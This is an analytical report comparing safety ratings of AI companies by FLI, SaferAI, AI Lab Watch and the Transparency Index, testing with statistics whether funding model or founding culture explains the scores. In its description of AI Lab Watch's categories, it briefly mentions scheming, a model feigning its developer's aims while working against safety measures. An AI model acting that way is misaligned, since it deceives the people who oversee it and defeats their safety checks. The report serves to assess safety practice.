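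Meta leads Google DeepMind by less than a point. If SaferAI raised Google DeepMind from 25% to 75% on the single question of whether it states its risk tolerance in words, Google DeepMind would gain 50 × 0.267 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 1.2 points under the weights above, enough to pass Meta. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is about as small. SaferAI would have to change its scores on many criteria to remove the 12-point gap between OpenAI and Meta.

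G42 ranks third, with a disclosure that SaferAI helped write its framework. This could raise G42's score even if SaferAI did not mark it generously, because a company advised by its rater will tend to include what the rater looks for. G42's best dimension is governance, at 38%, where a company can adopt established practice from other industries without solving any research problems. FLI, AI Lab Watch and the Foundation Model Transparency Index do not cover G42, so its score cannot be compared with theirs. Removing G42 would not change the order of the remaining companies.

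SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its December 2025 scores for Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind are based on older documents. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, and Meta and Google DeepMind revised theirs in April. OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks had not changed by June. SaferAI gave Anthropic's policy 34% before the company weakened its pledge to pause, so that score does not apply to the version now in force.

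### What happened when SaferAI changed what it read

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that Anthropic scored highest, at 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". Google DeepMind came second and OpenAI third, both "weak". Meta and Mistral were "very weak", and xAI got zero because it had published almost nothing about managing risk.

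For the first edition, SaferAI considered every public document, including research papers and the reports companies release with new models. For the second, it read only the frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) dates the second edition to July 17, 2025. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Google DeepMind fell from second to fourth. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

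Stelling and colleagues defend the narrower scope because a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic published work on open-ended red-teaming (letting testers attack a model in any way they like) in 2022. If the practice is missing from its current framework, an outsider can't tell whether the company still does it. They also point out that companies differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting research could favour the larger ones.

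Between the two editions, SaferAI changed its criteria and scale as well as its scope. Meta and xAI also published frameworks in that time, so part of Meta's rise reflects its new framework. Campos's explanation still fits the scores well, because Google DeepMind's strength is research, which SaferAI had stopped counting.

A rater's choice of what to read could easily skew a comparison of funding models. Reading everything favours companies that can afford large research teams, whether a parent or investors provide the money, while reading only frameworks favours companies that write firm policies, which costs very little. Here the effect on the funding groups is limited because Google DeepMind and Meta are both divisions, and one moved up as the other moved down.

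### AI Lab Watch, the Transparency Index and Berkeley

Zach Stein-Perlman produced AI Lab Watch (2025) alone and chose its categories based on his main concern, that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On July 13, 2025, he gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. He last updated the scorecard in September 2025, so it doesn't cover anything the companies have done since.

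Risk assessment, which covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, has the largest weight at 27%. Another 21% goes to preventing scheming, where a model pretends to share its developer's aims while working against safety measures. No company scored more than 8% in that category. The other categories are safety research that helps the whole field (14%), preventing catastrophic misuse (12%), preparing for extreme security (12%), sharing information about risks (8%) and planning (6%).

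Most of Meta's score came from research, where its 28% contributed 0.14 × 28 = 3.9 points. All the other categories together added less than one point. SaferAI, which doesn't score research, gave Meta 22% the same month, slightly more than it gave Google DeepMind. Meta's written policy was evidently better than the rest of its record would suggest.

Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he sees the scorecard mostly as a collection of information, though he thought its numbers were much better than any available substitute. On the site, he describes the scores and weights as largely judgment calls.

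The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a different subject. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities check companies against 100 indicators of openness, many of which have little to do with safety, such as where training data came from and how much energy training used. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, sort thirteen companies into three groups:

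| Group | Companies | Average out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. The middle group includes both Anthropic, which FLI ranks first, and DeepSeek, to which FLI gives a failing grade. Google scored higher than OpenAI, and OpenAI higher than Meta. Among the six companies that have appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI led in 2023 but now rank last and second to last.

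Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score across all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, but Amazon lost only 2. Scores fell partly because the team set stricter standards for several indicators, and partly because companies withheld information that they had disclosed before.

In this index, companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than the six, including Anthropic, for which the researchers had to collect the information themselves. A low score can therefore mean that a company has something to hide, or only that it didn't want to prepare a long report.

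In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against a list of high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. They found that the companies followed the practices to varying degrees and called for better documentation and controls, including in risk assessment and post-release practices, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The selection is unusually well suited to the funding question because it includes two independent American labs and two divisions of American companies. But four companies is a very small sample, and the reported finding does not rank them.

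### How closely do the rankings match?

FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch all published scores in July 2025, which allows a fair comparison. They have five companies in common.

| Company | FLI | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (1st) | 35% (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) |
| xAI | 1.23 (4th) | 18% (5th) | 3% (5th) |
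| Meta | 1.06 (5th) | 22% (3rd) | 5% (4th) |

The three scales have nothing in common, so it is better to compare ranks than scores. Spearman's rank correlation does this with a single number. It is 1 if two raters put the companies in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

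where n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Squaring means that one large disagreement counts for more than several small ones.

FLI and SaferAI give Anthropic and OpenAI the same ranks. They differ by one place on Google DeepMind, one on xAI and two on Meta, so the squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Spearman's rank correlation is therefore 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.8 for FLI and AI Lab Watch, and 0.7 for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch.

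Later editions give similar results. SaferAI's December 2025 scores have a correlation of 0.7 with FLI's scores from the same month, and 0.9 with FLI's Summer 2026 scores. The correlation rose only because Meta and xAI changed places in FLI's ranking. The more obvious explanation is that xAI's record got worse, though FLI's panel may instead have come round to SaferAI's view of the two companies.

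With so few companies, a high correlation can arise by luck. There are 120 ways to order five companies. A rater who picked one at random would have a 12% chance (14 of the 120) of a correlation of 0.7 or higher with another rater, and a 4% chance (5 of the 120) of 0.9 or higher. Much of the agreement also comes from Anthropic, which every rater puts first. Without Anthropic, the July 2025 correlation between FLI and SaferAI drops to 0.4.

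Four companies in FLI's latest edition (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) have no framework for SaferAI to rate, although Z.ai and Mistral had promised one at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Giving each of them a zero would enlarge the sample to nine companies, with these four tied for last place. The correlation between FLI's Summer 2026 and SaferAI's December 2025 rankings would then be 0.85, using a formula that allows for ties. But the extra companies add less evidence of agreement than they seem to, because FLI also marks companies down for having no framework, which makes some of the agreement automatic.

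Ranks also leave out the size of the gaps between companies, and FLI and SaferAI put the big drop in different places. In SaferAI's table it comes after OpenAI and separates the two independent labs from the two divisions. In FLI's it comes one place later, after Google DeepMind. This matters for the funding question because SaferAI's scores for these four companies, taken alone, suggest that independent labs are far ahead, while FLI's suggest that Meta is far behind.

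### Shared evidence and shared backers

Agreement between raters is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately, rather than by repeating the same source.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has used SaferAI's work for its safety frameworks domain since at least Summer 2025. The evidence sheets for that edition included percentage scores on SaferAI's criteria for risk analysis and governance. For example, *Risk Governance* (2025) lists scores for whether each company has an executive risk officer, with 75% for Anthropic and zero for the other four. Reviewers would find such scores hard to ignore. The Summer 2026 sheets instead describe each framework in words, which makes the two sets of ratings more independent of each other than before.

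FLI also uses AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research in its existential safety domain. It adds papers published after Stein-Perlman's last update and covers companies he left out. This shared list could also make the two raters agree.

As a rough test of how much the borrowing matters, we can drop both of these domains from FLI's Summer 2026 scores. The five shared companies would stay in the same order, and the correlation with SaferAI would still be 0.9. The closest gap is between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI leads by 0.27 points overall, or 1.62 points summed across the six domains. In the two dropped domains, OpenAI has a C+ and a D+, and Google DeepMind has a C and a D. Each pair of grades can differ by at most 0.7 points, so OpenAI would still lead by a total of at least 0.2 points across the remaining four domains.

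So borrowed evidence does not explain why the raters agree, at least in 2026. A shared outlook is harder to rule out. Yoshua Bengio endorsed SaferAI's ratings in October 2024 and served on FLI's first panel two months later. Chow reported that SaferAI's main funders were Founders Pledge, a nonprofit, and Jaan Tallinn, the FLI co-founder who led Anthropic's first large funding round. Because of this shared connection, SaferAI's ratings cannot dispel a suspicion that Tallinn's money helps Anthropic's grade at FLI. But SaferAI publishes its reasons, and its scores put Anthropic only one point ahead of OpenAI.

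The Transparency Index is a better check, since a university team runs it. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, but the scores were final by then. The index also places Anthropic above OpenAI. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough to earn the point on all but two of the indicators where OpenAI did, and on others as well. The two exceptions were rewards for reporting flaws in AI systems and policies on keeping and deleting data. This supports Anthropic's lead on openness, but not necessarily on anything else.

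### Ratings of AI developers and ESG ratings

Investors have had the same problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. One agency can rate a company highly while another rates it as mediocre. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared ratings from six agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found that the correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

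The raters of AI developers seem to agree more, with rank correlations of 0.7 to 0.9. But five AI companies allow only a crude comparison of ranks, whereas Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon correlated the scores of hundreds of companies. Five companies that range from Anthropic to xAI are also easier to rank than hundreds of ordinary firms, many of them similar.

They attributed 56% of the disagreement between agencies to measurement, where agencies assess the same quality in different ways, and 38% to scope, where agencies cover different qualities. Differences in weighting accounted for only 6%. They also found a rater effect, in which an agency with a favorable overall view of a company tended to score it higher on individual items.

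Google DeepMind's fall in SaferAI's ranking suggests that scope matters among the AI raters. Stelling and colleagues cite scope to explain why they rank Meta above Google DeepMind while FLI and AI Lab Watch do the opposite. But scope can't be the whole reason, because in Summer 2026 FLI's reviewers graded frameworks on SaferAI's own indicators and still gave Google DeepMind a higher grade (C) than Meta (C-). The remaining disagreement may be due to both companies revising their frameworks that April. Reviewers who admire Google DeepMind's research might also interpret the word "may" in its framework more charitably.

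AI Lab Watch's category weights barely affect its ranking, even though it gives risk assessment four and a half times the weight of planning. If all seven categories had equal weights, Anthropic would score 26% instead of 27%, Google DeepMind 20% instead of 21%, and OpenAI 15% instead of 17%. The order would change only in that Meta and xAI would tie at 4%.

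## Do independent labs or Big Tech divisions score better?

Neither group is clearly ahead. In the Summer 2026 edition of the FLI Index, the three Big Tech divisions average 1.40 and the six independent labs 1.21, if xAI counts as independent. If xAI counts as part of its new owner, SpaceX, the independents lead 1.32 to 1.21. On SaferAI's ratings, the groups are about one percentage point apart. The raters don't publish averages by funding model, so this section's averages and tests are new calculations from their published scores, with each company weighted equally.

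### How much depends on xAI

The divisions are Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, and the independents (in order of score) are Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral:

- Divisions: (2.01 + 1.32 + 0.87) ÷ 3 = 1.40
- Independents: (2.66 + 2.28 + 0.88 + 0.65 + 0.47 + 0.33) ÷ 6 = 1.21

xAI's 0.65 is below both averages, so whichever group it joins looks worse. Moving it to the divisions raises the independents by 0.11 and lowers the divisions by 0.19. That is a swing of 0.30 points, more than the gap between the groups under either grouping. Without xAI, the divisions lead by 1.40 to 1.32, which is close to a tie.

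xAI could reasonably be classified as an independent lab or as a division of a larger company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists it as "SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)", but xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since June 30, still names xAI LLC as the developer. Much of the record that reviewers graded also predates the sale, which supports classifying xAI as independent. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute, xAI had last updated its public system prompts (the standing instructions for its chatbot) in December 2025.

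Z.ai is easier to classify as an independent lab, even though it now has public shareholders. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) describes it as the world's first listed company whose core business is general-purpose AI models.

FLI's choice of companies matters about as much as the classification of xAI. The two lowest scores belong to independent labs, Mistral (a newcomer) and DeepSeek (which FLI kept in as an exception). Without Mistral, the independents would average 1.39. Without either company, they would average 1.62 and lead the divisions by 0.22, even with xAI counted as independent. FLI doesn't grade Microsoft or Amazon, and including them could also change the divisions' average considerably.

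The independent labs average 1.21, but none of them scores near that. Anthropic and OpenAI are far above it, and the other four are all below 0.9. Comparing companies in pairs avoids relying on that average. Of the 18 possible pairings of a division with an independent lab, the division scores higher in 11, or 61%. Google DeepMind and Meta each score higher than four independent labs. Alibaba Cloud scores higher than three and 0.01 below Z.ai.

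### The same comparison in earlier editions

The lead has changed hands with every edition. xAI counts as independent in the first three, which FLI published before the SpaceX purchase.

| Edition | Independent labs | Big Tech divisions | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.33 (4 companies) | 1.10 (2) | Independents by 0.23 |
| Summer 2025 | 1.39 (5) | 1.41 (2) | Divisions by 0.02 |
| Winter 2025 | 1.66 (5) | 1.39 (3) | Independents by 0.27 |
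| Summer 2026, xAI independent | 1.21 (6) | 1.40 (3) | Divisions by 0.19 |
| Summer 2026, xAI in SpaceX | 1.32 (5) | 1.21 (4) | Independents by 0.11 |

Counting xAI as independent, the divisions' average score rose by 0.46 points relative to the independents' between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. The divisions' own average hardly changed, since Meta's rise roughly offset small falls at Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. Mistral's arrival accounts for 0.18 of the shift. Another 0.27 came from lower scores at the five independents already in the index, nearly all of it from DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai. Anthropic and OpenAI together lost only 0.04 points. The independents' average fell because of the lowest-scoring companies, whose scores are also the noisiest.

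Four independent labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and xAI) and two Big Tech divisions (Google DeepMind and Meta) appear in all four of the Future of Life Institute's editions. Among these six, the independents led by 0.23, 0.24 and 0.23 points in the first three editions, then trailed by 0.05 in Summer 2026. So the divisions' tiny lead in the Summer 2025 edition was entirely due to DeepSeek, which joined the independents in that edition with a score of 0.37.

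That early lead stayed surprisingly steady, given how much FLI changed its indicators after the first edition. Both groups' averages rose by about 0.3 points at that time, as one would expect if the new test were easier for everyone. About half of the later reversal came from a fall in xAI's score, in the only edition where xAI's classification is in doubt.

### American companies only

Most of the clear independents are foreign, which could be hiding an advantage of independence. Among American-owned companies alone, and without xAI, the independents lead by 2.47 to 1.67:

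- Anthropic and OpenAI: (2.66 + 2.28) ÷ 2 = 2.47
- Google DeepMind and Meta: (2.01 + 1.32) ÷ 2 = 1.67

This is the largest gap in favour of either group so far, and the same four companies have shown a similar gap, between 0.6 and 1.0 points, in every edition. Much of it is due to Meta. Google DeepMind scores 0.27 below OpenAI but 0.69 above Meta, so its score is closer to the independents' than to the other division's. Counting xAI as an independent would shrink the independents' lead to 1.86 against 1.67, while counting it as a division would widen the lead to 2.47 against 1.33.

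Among the three Chinese companies, however, the Big Tech division scores higher. Alibaba Cloud scores 0.87, above the 0.68 average of Z.ai and DeepSeek, although it trailed them by 0.98 to 1.07 in Winter 2025.

It is possible to use both countries' results at once, by giving the independents the same national mix as the divisions. Two of the three divisions are American-owned and one is Chinese, so the American independents' average should count for two thirds and the Chinese independents' for one third. Leaving out xAI and Mistral:

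⅔ × 2.47 + ⅓ × 0.675 = 1.87

Without xAI, the independents lead the divisions by 0.47 points on this measure, whereas they trailed by 0.08 before the adjustment. Including xAI among the American independents lowers the adjusted average to 1.47 and the lead to 0.07. The adjustment supports the suspicion that nationality hides some advantage of independence, but the size of that advantage again depends on a single company.

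### Could the gaps be due to chance?

With so few companies, the two groups' scores would differ somewhat even if funding made no difference. A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. It suits small samples because it doesn't assume the scores follow a particular distribution.

The three Big Tech divisions average 1.40 in the Summer 2026 scores. If funding had nothing to do with the scores, the "division" labels could have landed on any three of the nine companies, which gives 84 possible trios. Of these, 30 average at least 1.40, including the real one. The highest average is 2.32, for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

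The p-value is the share of groupings that do at least as well, here 30 of 84, or 36%. Researchers usually want it below 5% before they treat a result as more than luck. This p-value is one-sided because it counts only gaps in the divisions' favour. People disagree about which type of developer is more careful, so it would be fairer to count gaps at least as large in either direction. That gives 60 of 84, or 71%.

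The gaps under the other groupings are also consistent with chance. With xAI counted under SpaceX, 57 of the 126 ways to choose four companies from nine give an average at or below the divisions' 1.21, a p-value of 45%. The figure is 6 of 15 pairs (40%) for December 2024 and 11 of 21 pairs (52%) for Summer 2025. The independents' lead in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition is the most unusual, with 12 of 56 trios averaging as low as the divisions (21%). All these p-values are one-sided in favour of whichever group led, which makes them lower than two-sided values would be.

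The American comparison has a different problem, which is that it includes only four companies. There are only six ways to label two of them independent and two of them divisions. Anthropic and OpenAI have the top two scores, so the real split is the most extreme of the six, and its one-sided p-value is 1 in 6, or 17%. With two companies a side, the p-value couldn't be lower even if both independents had earned an A+ and both divisions an F. The lowest possible value would be 1 in 20, or 5%, with three companies a side and 1 in 70 with four.

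Anthropic and OpenAI also took the top two places among these four in Summer 2025 and Winter 2025. The three results are not independent, because a panel that changed only gradually graded the same four companies each time. Their probabilities therefore can't be multiplied together to get 1 in 216.

The high p-values are also poor evidence that funding makes no difference. With nine companies, the divisions would have had to be one of the four highest-scoring trios to get a p-value below 5%. The fourth-highest trio, Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai, averages 1.94, against 0.94 for the other six companies. So the divisions would have needed a lead of about one point, the distance from a D to a C, and the independents would have needed a similar lead. Funding could plausibly make a difference of half a point, which would matter a good deal, but this test would probably miss it.

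### SaferAI's averages and their spread

SaferAI rates more companies than FLI does on the Big Tech side. Its December 2025 scores cover five independent labs and four clear Big Tech companies:

- Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Magic and Cohere: (34 + 33 + 16 + 11 + 8) ÷ 5 = 20.4%
- Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon: (21 + 20 + 18 + 18) ÷ 4 = 19.3%

xAI is not a difficulty here, because SaferAI scored a framework that xAI had published before SpaceX bought it. Of the 126 ways to choose four of these nine companies, 51 give an average as low as Big Tech's. That makes a one-sided p-value of 40%, about the same as for FLI.

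The smaller companies make a big difference. Among the five companies that FLI also grades, the independents lead by 27.7% to 20.5%. Magic and Cohere then pull the independents down by more than 7 points, while Microsoft and Amazon cost Big Tech only about 1. Cohere's 8% may partly reflect a difference of subject. As METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* points out, Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks emphasise risks in particular fields of use and don't focus only on catastrophes, which are SaferAI's main concern. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

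These averages leave out NVIDIA, Naver and G42, which are hard to classify. Counting G42 as independent and the other two as Big Tech would widen the independents' lead to 21.0% against 17.2%. This classification favours the independents most, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

The two groups' scores differ much more in spread than in average. Independent labs range from 8% to 34%, while Big Tech companies range only from 18% to 21%. All four Big Tech companies scored below OpenAI (33%) and above xAI (16%), so each did worse than two independent labs and better than three.

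A permutation test can also compare spread. Of the 126 possible groups of four, only the real Big Tech group has a range as narrow as 3 points, which gives a p-value of 0.8%. This is the only striking result in the comparison, but it calls for caution because the narrow range was visible in the table before anyone thought of testing it, and anyone who looks at enough features of nine numbers will find one that seems odd. FLI's scores also offer little support. The three Big Tech divisions it rates range from 0.87 to 2.01 in Summer 2026, and 25 of the 84 possible trios (30%) have a range at least as narrow.

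The Big Tech frameworks also differ more than their total scores suggest. The table gives each group's average score on each of SaferAI's four dimensions, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

| Dimension | Independent labs | Big Tech companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 19.8% (7–32) | 15.8% (7–23) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17.8% (5–28) | 19.3% (13–27) |
| Risk treatment | 20.8% (5–41) | 24.5% (20–28) |
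| Risk governance | 23.4% (7–49) | 18.3% (12–25) |
| Overall | 20.4% (8–34) | 19.3% (18–21) |

On individual dimensions, the Big Tech companies' scores differ by 8 to 16 points. Meta scores 23% for identifying risks and Microsoft 7%, but Microsoft makes up the difference on risk treatment and governance. Their totals are therefore nearly identical partly because their strengths and weaknesses happen to cancel out. Even so, Big Tech has a narrower range of scores than the independent labs on every dimension, and a much narrower one on treatment and governance.

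If the difference in spread is real, neither version of the funding-model hypothesis predicts it, since both are about which group is better on average. One possible explanation is that a large listed company's lawyers, besides discouraging firm promises, won't let it publish a very thin policy, while a start-up's policy depends more on what its particular founders care about. Size could also matter, since Magic and Cohere are far smaller than any company in the other group and may have fewer people to write such documents.

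The governance scores more directly test the idea that a parent company weakens a division's controls. Independents lead by 5 points on governance, but almost entirely because of Anthropic (49%) and OpenAI (35%). The other three average 11%, below Big Tech's 18.3%.

At least five of the nine scores are out of date because they describe documents that the companies have since replaced. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February, and xAI's new framework dates from June. Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind have also revised theirs. The range is only 3 points, so one changed score could be enough to end Big Tech's uniformity.

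### The companies with no framework to score

SaferAI can score a framework only if it exists, so an average of its scores leaves out developers without one. If those developers come mostly from one group, that group looks better than it should.

Twenty organisations promised to publish a framework under the commitments that began at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve that did. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that have not: Mistral, Z.ai, 01.AI, MiniMax, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. The last is a government-backed research institute in Abu Dhabi and belongs to neither funding group. The other five are start-ups and would count as independent labs.

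Scoring these five as zero would halve the independents' average from 20.4% to 10.2% (102 ÷ 10), well below Big Tech's unchanged 19.3%.

That comparison is unfair to the independents because some Big Tech companies are missing too. METR notes that IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices, without a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba have neither promised nor published a framework. The averages below include the missing companies in stages, each scored as zero.

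| Companies included | Independent labs | Big Tech companies |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks only | 20.4% (5 companies) | 19.3% (4) |
| Plus the five start-ups | 10.2% (10) | 19.3% (4) |
| Plus IBM and Samsung | 10.2% (10) | 12.8% (6) |
| Plus DeepSeek and Alibaba | 9.3% (11) | 11.0% (7) |

Big Tech's lead over independent labs shrinks from 9 points to less than 3 if companies missing from the ratings are counted as zeros in both groups. IBM and Samsung would probably score a little above zero for what they have published, which would widen the lead slightly.

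Keeping the promise to publish a framework is a simple test of safety practice that doesn't depend on anyone's scoring. Five of the ten independents that made the promise have published one, compared with four of the six Big Tech companies. If funding had no effect on which nine of the sixteen companies published, Big Tech would still do at least this well 45% of the time by chance.

None of the five start-ups appears to have published a safety framework since SaferAI's ratings. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written after Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, counts eleven other companies with similar frameworks, so the total is still twelve. FLI found no framework from Z.ai or Mistral by June 3. The evidence on 01.AI, MiniMax and Inflection is weaker because METR's list is undated.

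A zero is the right score for a missing document, but it may be too harsh a judgment of the company. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, so Mistral may have a framework that only regulators have seen. Inflection lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, so it may have little left for a framework to cover. That explanation doesn't apply to Mistral, which in October 2026 launched Mistral Large 4, which it describes as its largest and most capable model to date.

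## Does founding culture explain the scores better than funding does?

Founding culture separates high scores from low ones much better than funding does. A company counts as safety-founded if its founders gave the safety of advanced AI as a main reason for starting it. In the Summer 2026 edition of the FLI Index, the three safety-founded companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) average 2.32 and the other six average 0.75. This gap of 1.56 points is about eight times the gap between divisions and independent labs. It is much harder to say whether culture caused it, partly because anyone who already knows the top three companies can find a flattering label for them. The averages and tests in this section are again new calculations from published scores.

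### How the companies began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg told an interviewer the next year that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. When Google bought the company in January 2014, for a reported $650 million, the founders obtained two unusual conditions, an ethics board at Google and a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology. Google never disclosed who sat on the board.

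DeepMind's founders later tried to regain its independence from Google. According to the biographer Sebastian Mallaby, as reported in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the effort, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go. The talks ended in 2021 without a deal.

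OpenAI began partly as a reaction to that sale. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later, in a message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he proposed a lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". By November the plan included a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Emails that OpenAI has published show that Altman also meant to mention the rule in researchers' employment contracts.

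The public launch put less weight on safety. OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with $1 billion in pledges, and wrote mostly about openness and sharing the benefits widely. In the version now on its website, OpenAI hopes AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on FLI's website on the day of the launch, reproduces the statement with that phrase ending "as is possible safely". Whoever changed the wording, the private emails are better evidence than the press release that safety was a founding aim.

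Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said his group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power. They were also more worried about safety, because they believed computing power alone would not give models good values.

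A 2026 Wall Street Journal account, which To Vima republished, also describes quarrels over power and credit. Amodei would not work with Greg Brockman and said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board. In his last weeks he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers of AI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Personal grievances don't rule out a sincere concern for safety, but they mean the split did not simply separate careful people from careless ones.

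The contrast with Meta and Mistral is fairly clear. Meta, then called Facebook, opened its AI lab in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed the idea that AI might take over the world. Researchers from DeepMind and Meta started Mistral in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute says its leaders consistently play down the most severe risks and sometimes dismiss them. The better-known accounts of how Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud began don't suggest that fear of AI was a main motive, though English-language accounts of their early days are less detailed.

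xAI is harder to sort. Musk had warned in 2017 that AI was a greater danger than North Korea. In March 2023 he signed FLI's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the same month in which he incorporated xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a company with a declared public purpose. When it launched in July, its website named Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, as Fortune (2023) reported. xAI gave up its benefit status by May 2024. The calculations below first leave it out of the safety-founded group, because its declared mission was to understand the universe, and then test what happens if it goes in.

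### The scores by founding culture

The gap between safety-founded companies and the rest has been wide in every FLI edition. It was 0.83 points in December 2024, 1.35 in Summer 2025, 1.28 in Winter 2025 and 1.56 in Summer 2026. The gap between funding models has never been more than 0.27 points and has changed direction each time.

Grouping the nine companies by founding culture accounts for 85% of the variation in their Summer 2026 scores, while grouping them by funding accounts for about 1%. The variation is measured by squaring the distance between each company's score and the average of all nine, 1.27, and adding up the results. The percentages show how much this total shrinks when each score is compared with the average of the company's own group instead.

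SaferAI's December 2025 ratings fit this pattern less closely because Google DeepMind, one of the safety-founded companies, scores 20%, a percentage point below Meta. Across the nine rated companies whose funding model is easy to classify, the three safety-founded companies average 29.0% and the other six average 15.3%. Founding culture accounts for 61% of the variation in scores, and funding for less than 1%.

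### Culture and funding together

Even if founding culture predicts scores, it distorts the comparison between funding models only if safety-founded companies are more common in one funding group than in the other. In FLI's latest edition, one of the three divisions and two of the six independent labs are safety-founded, which is a third of each group if xAI counts as independent. Giving both groups the same mix of founding cultures therefore doesn't change the divisions' lead of 0.19.

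Counting xAI as a division of SpaceX upsets the balance. Two of the five independents are then safety-founded, but only one of the four divisions. If safety-founded companies made up a quarter of the independents too, the independents' average would be

¼ × 2.47 + ¾ × 0.56 = 1.04

and their lead of 0.11 would become a deficit of 0.17. The same adjustment to SaferAI's scores lowers the independents from 20.4% to 17.1%, against 19.3% for Big Tech. So if founding culture has distorted the overall comparison at all, it has slightly flattered the independents.

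Founding culture also accounts for part of Anthropic and OpenAI's large lead among American-owned companies. Meta is the only one of those four companies that is not safety-founded. Without Meta, their lead over the remaining division, Google DeepMind, falls from 0.80 points to 0.46.

Those averages conceal a reversal. The table splits each rater's scores by culture and funding, with xAI among the independents that are not safety-founded.

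| Rating and founding culture | Independent labs | Big Tech divisions |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, safety-founded | 2.47 (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 2.01 (Google DeepMind) |
| FLI, other | 0.58 (Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral) | 1.10 (Meta, Alibaba Cloud) |
| SaferAI, safety-founded | 33.5% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 20% (Google DeepMind) |
| SaferAI, other | 11.7% (xAI, Magic, Cohere) | 19% (Meta, Microsoft, Amazon) |

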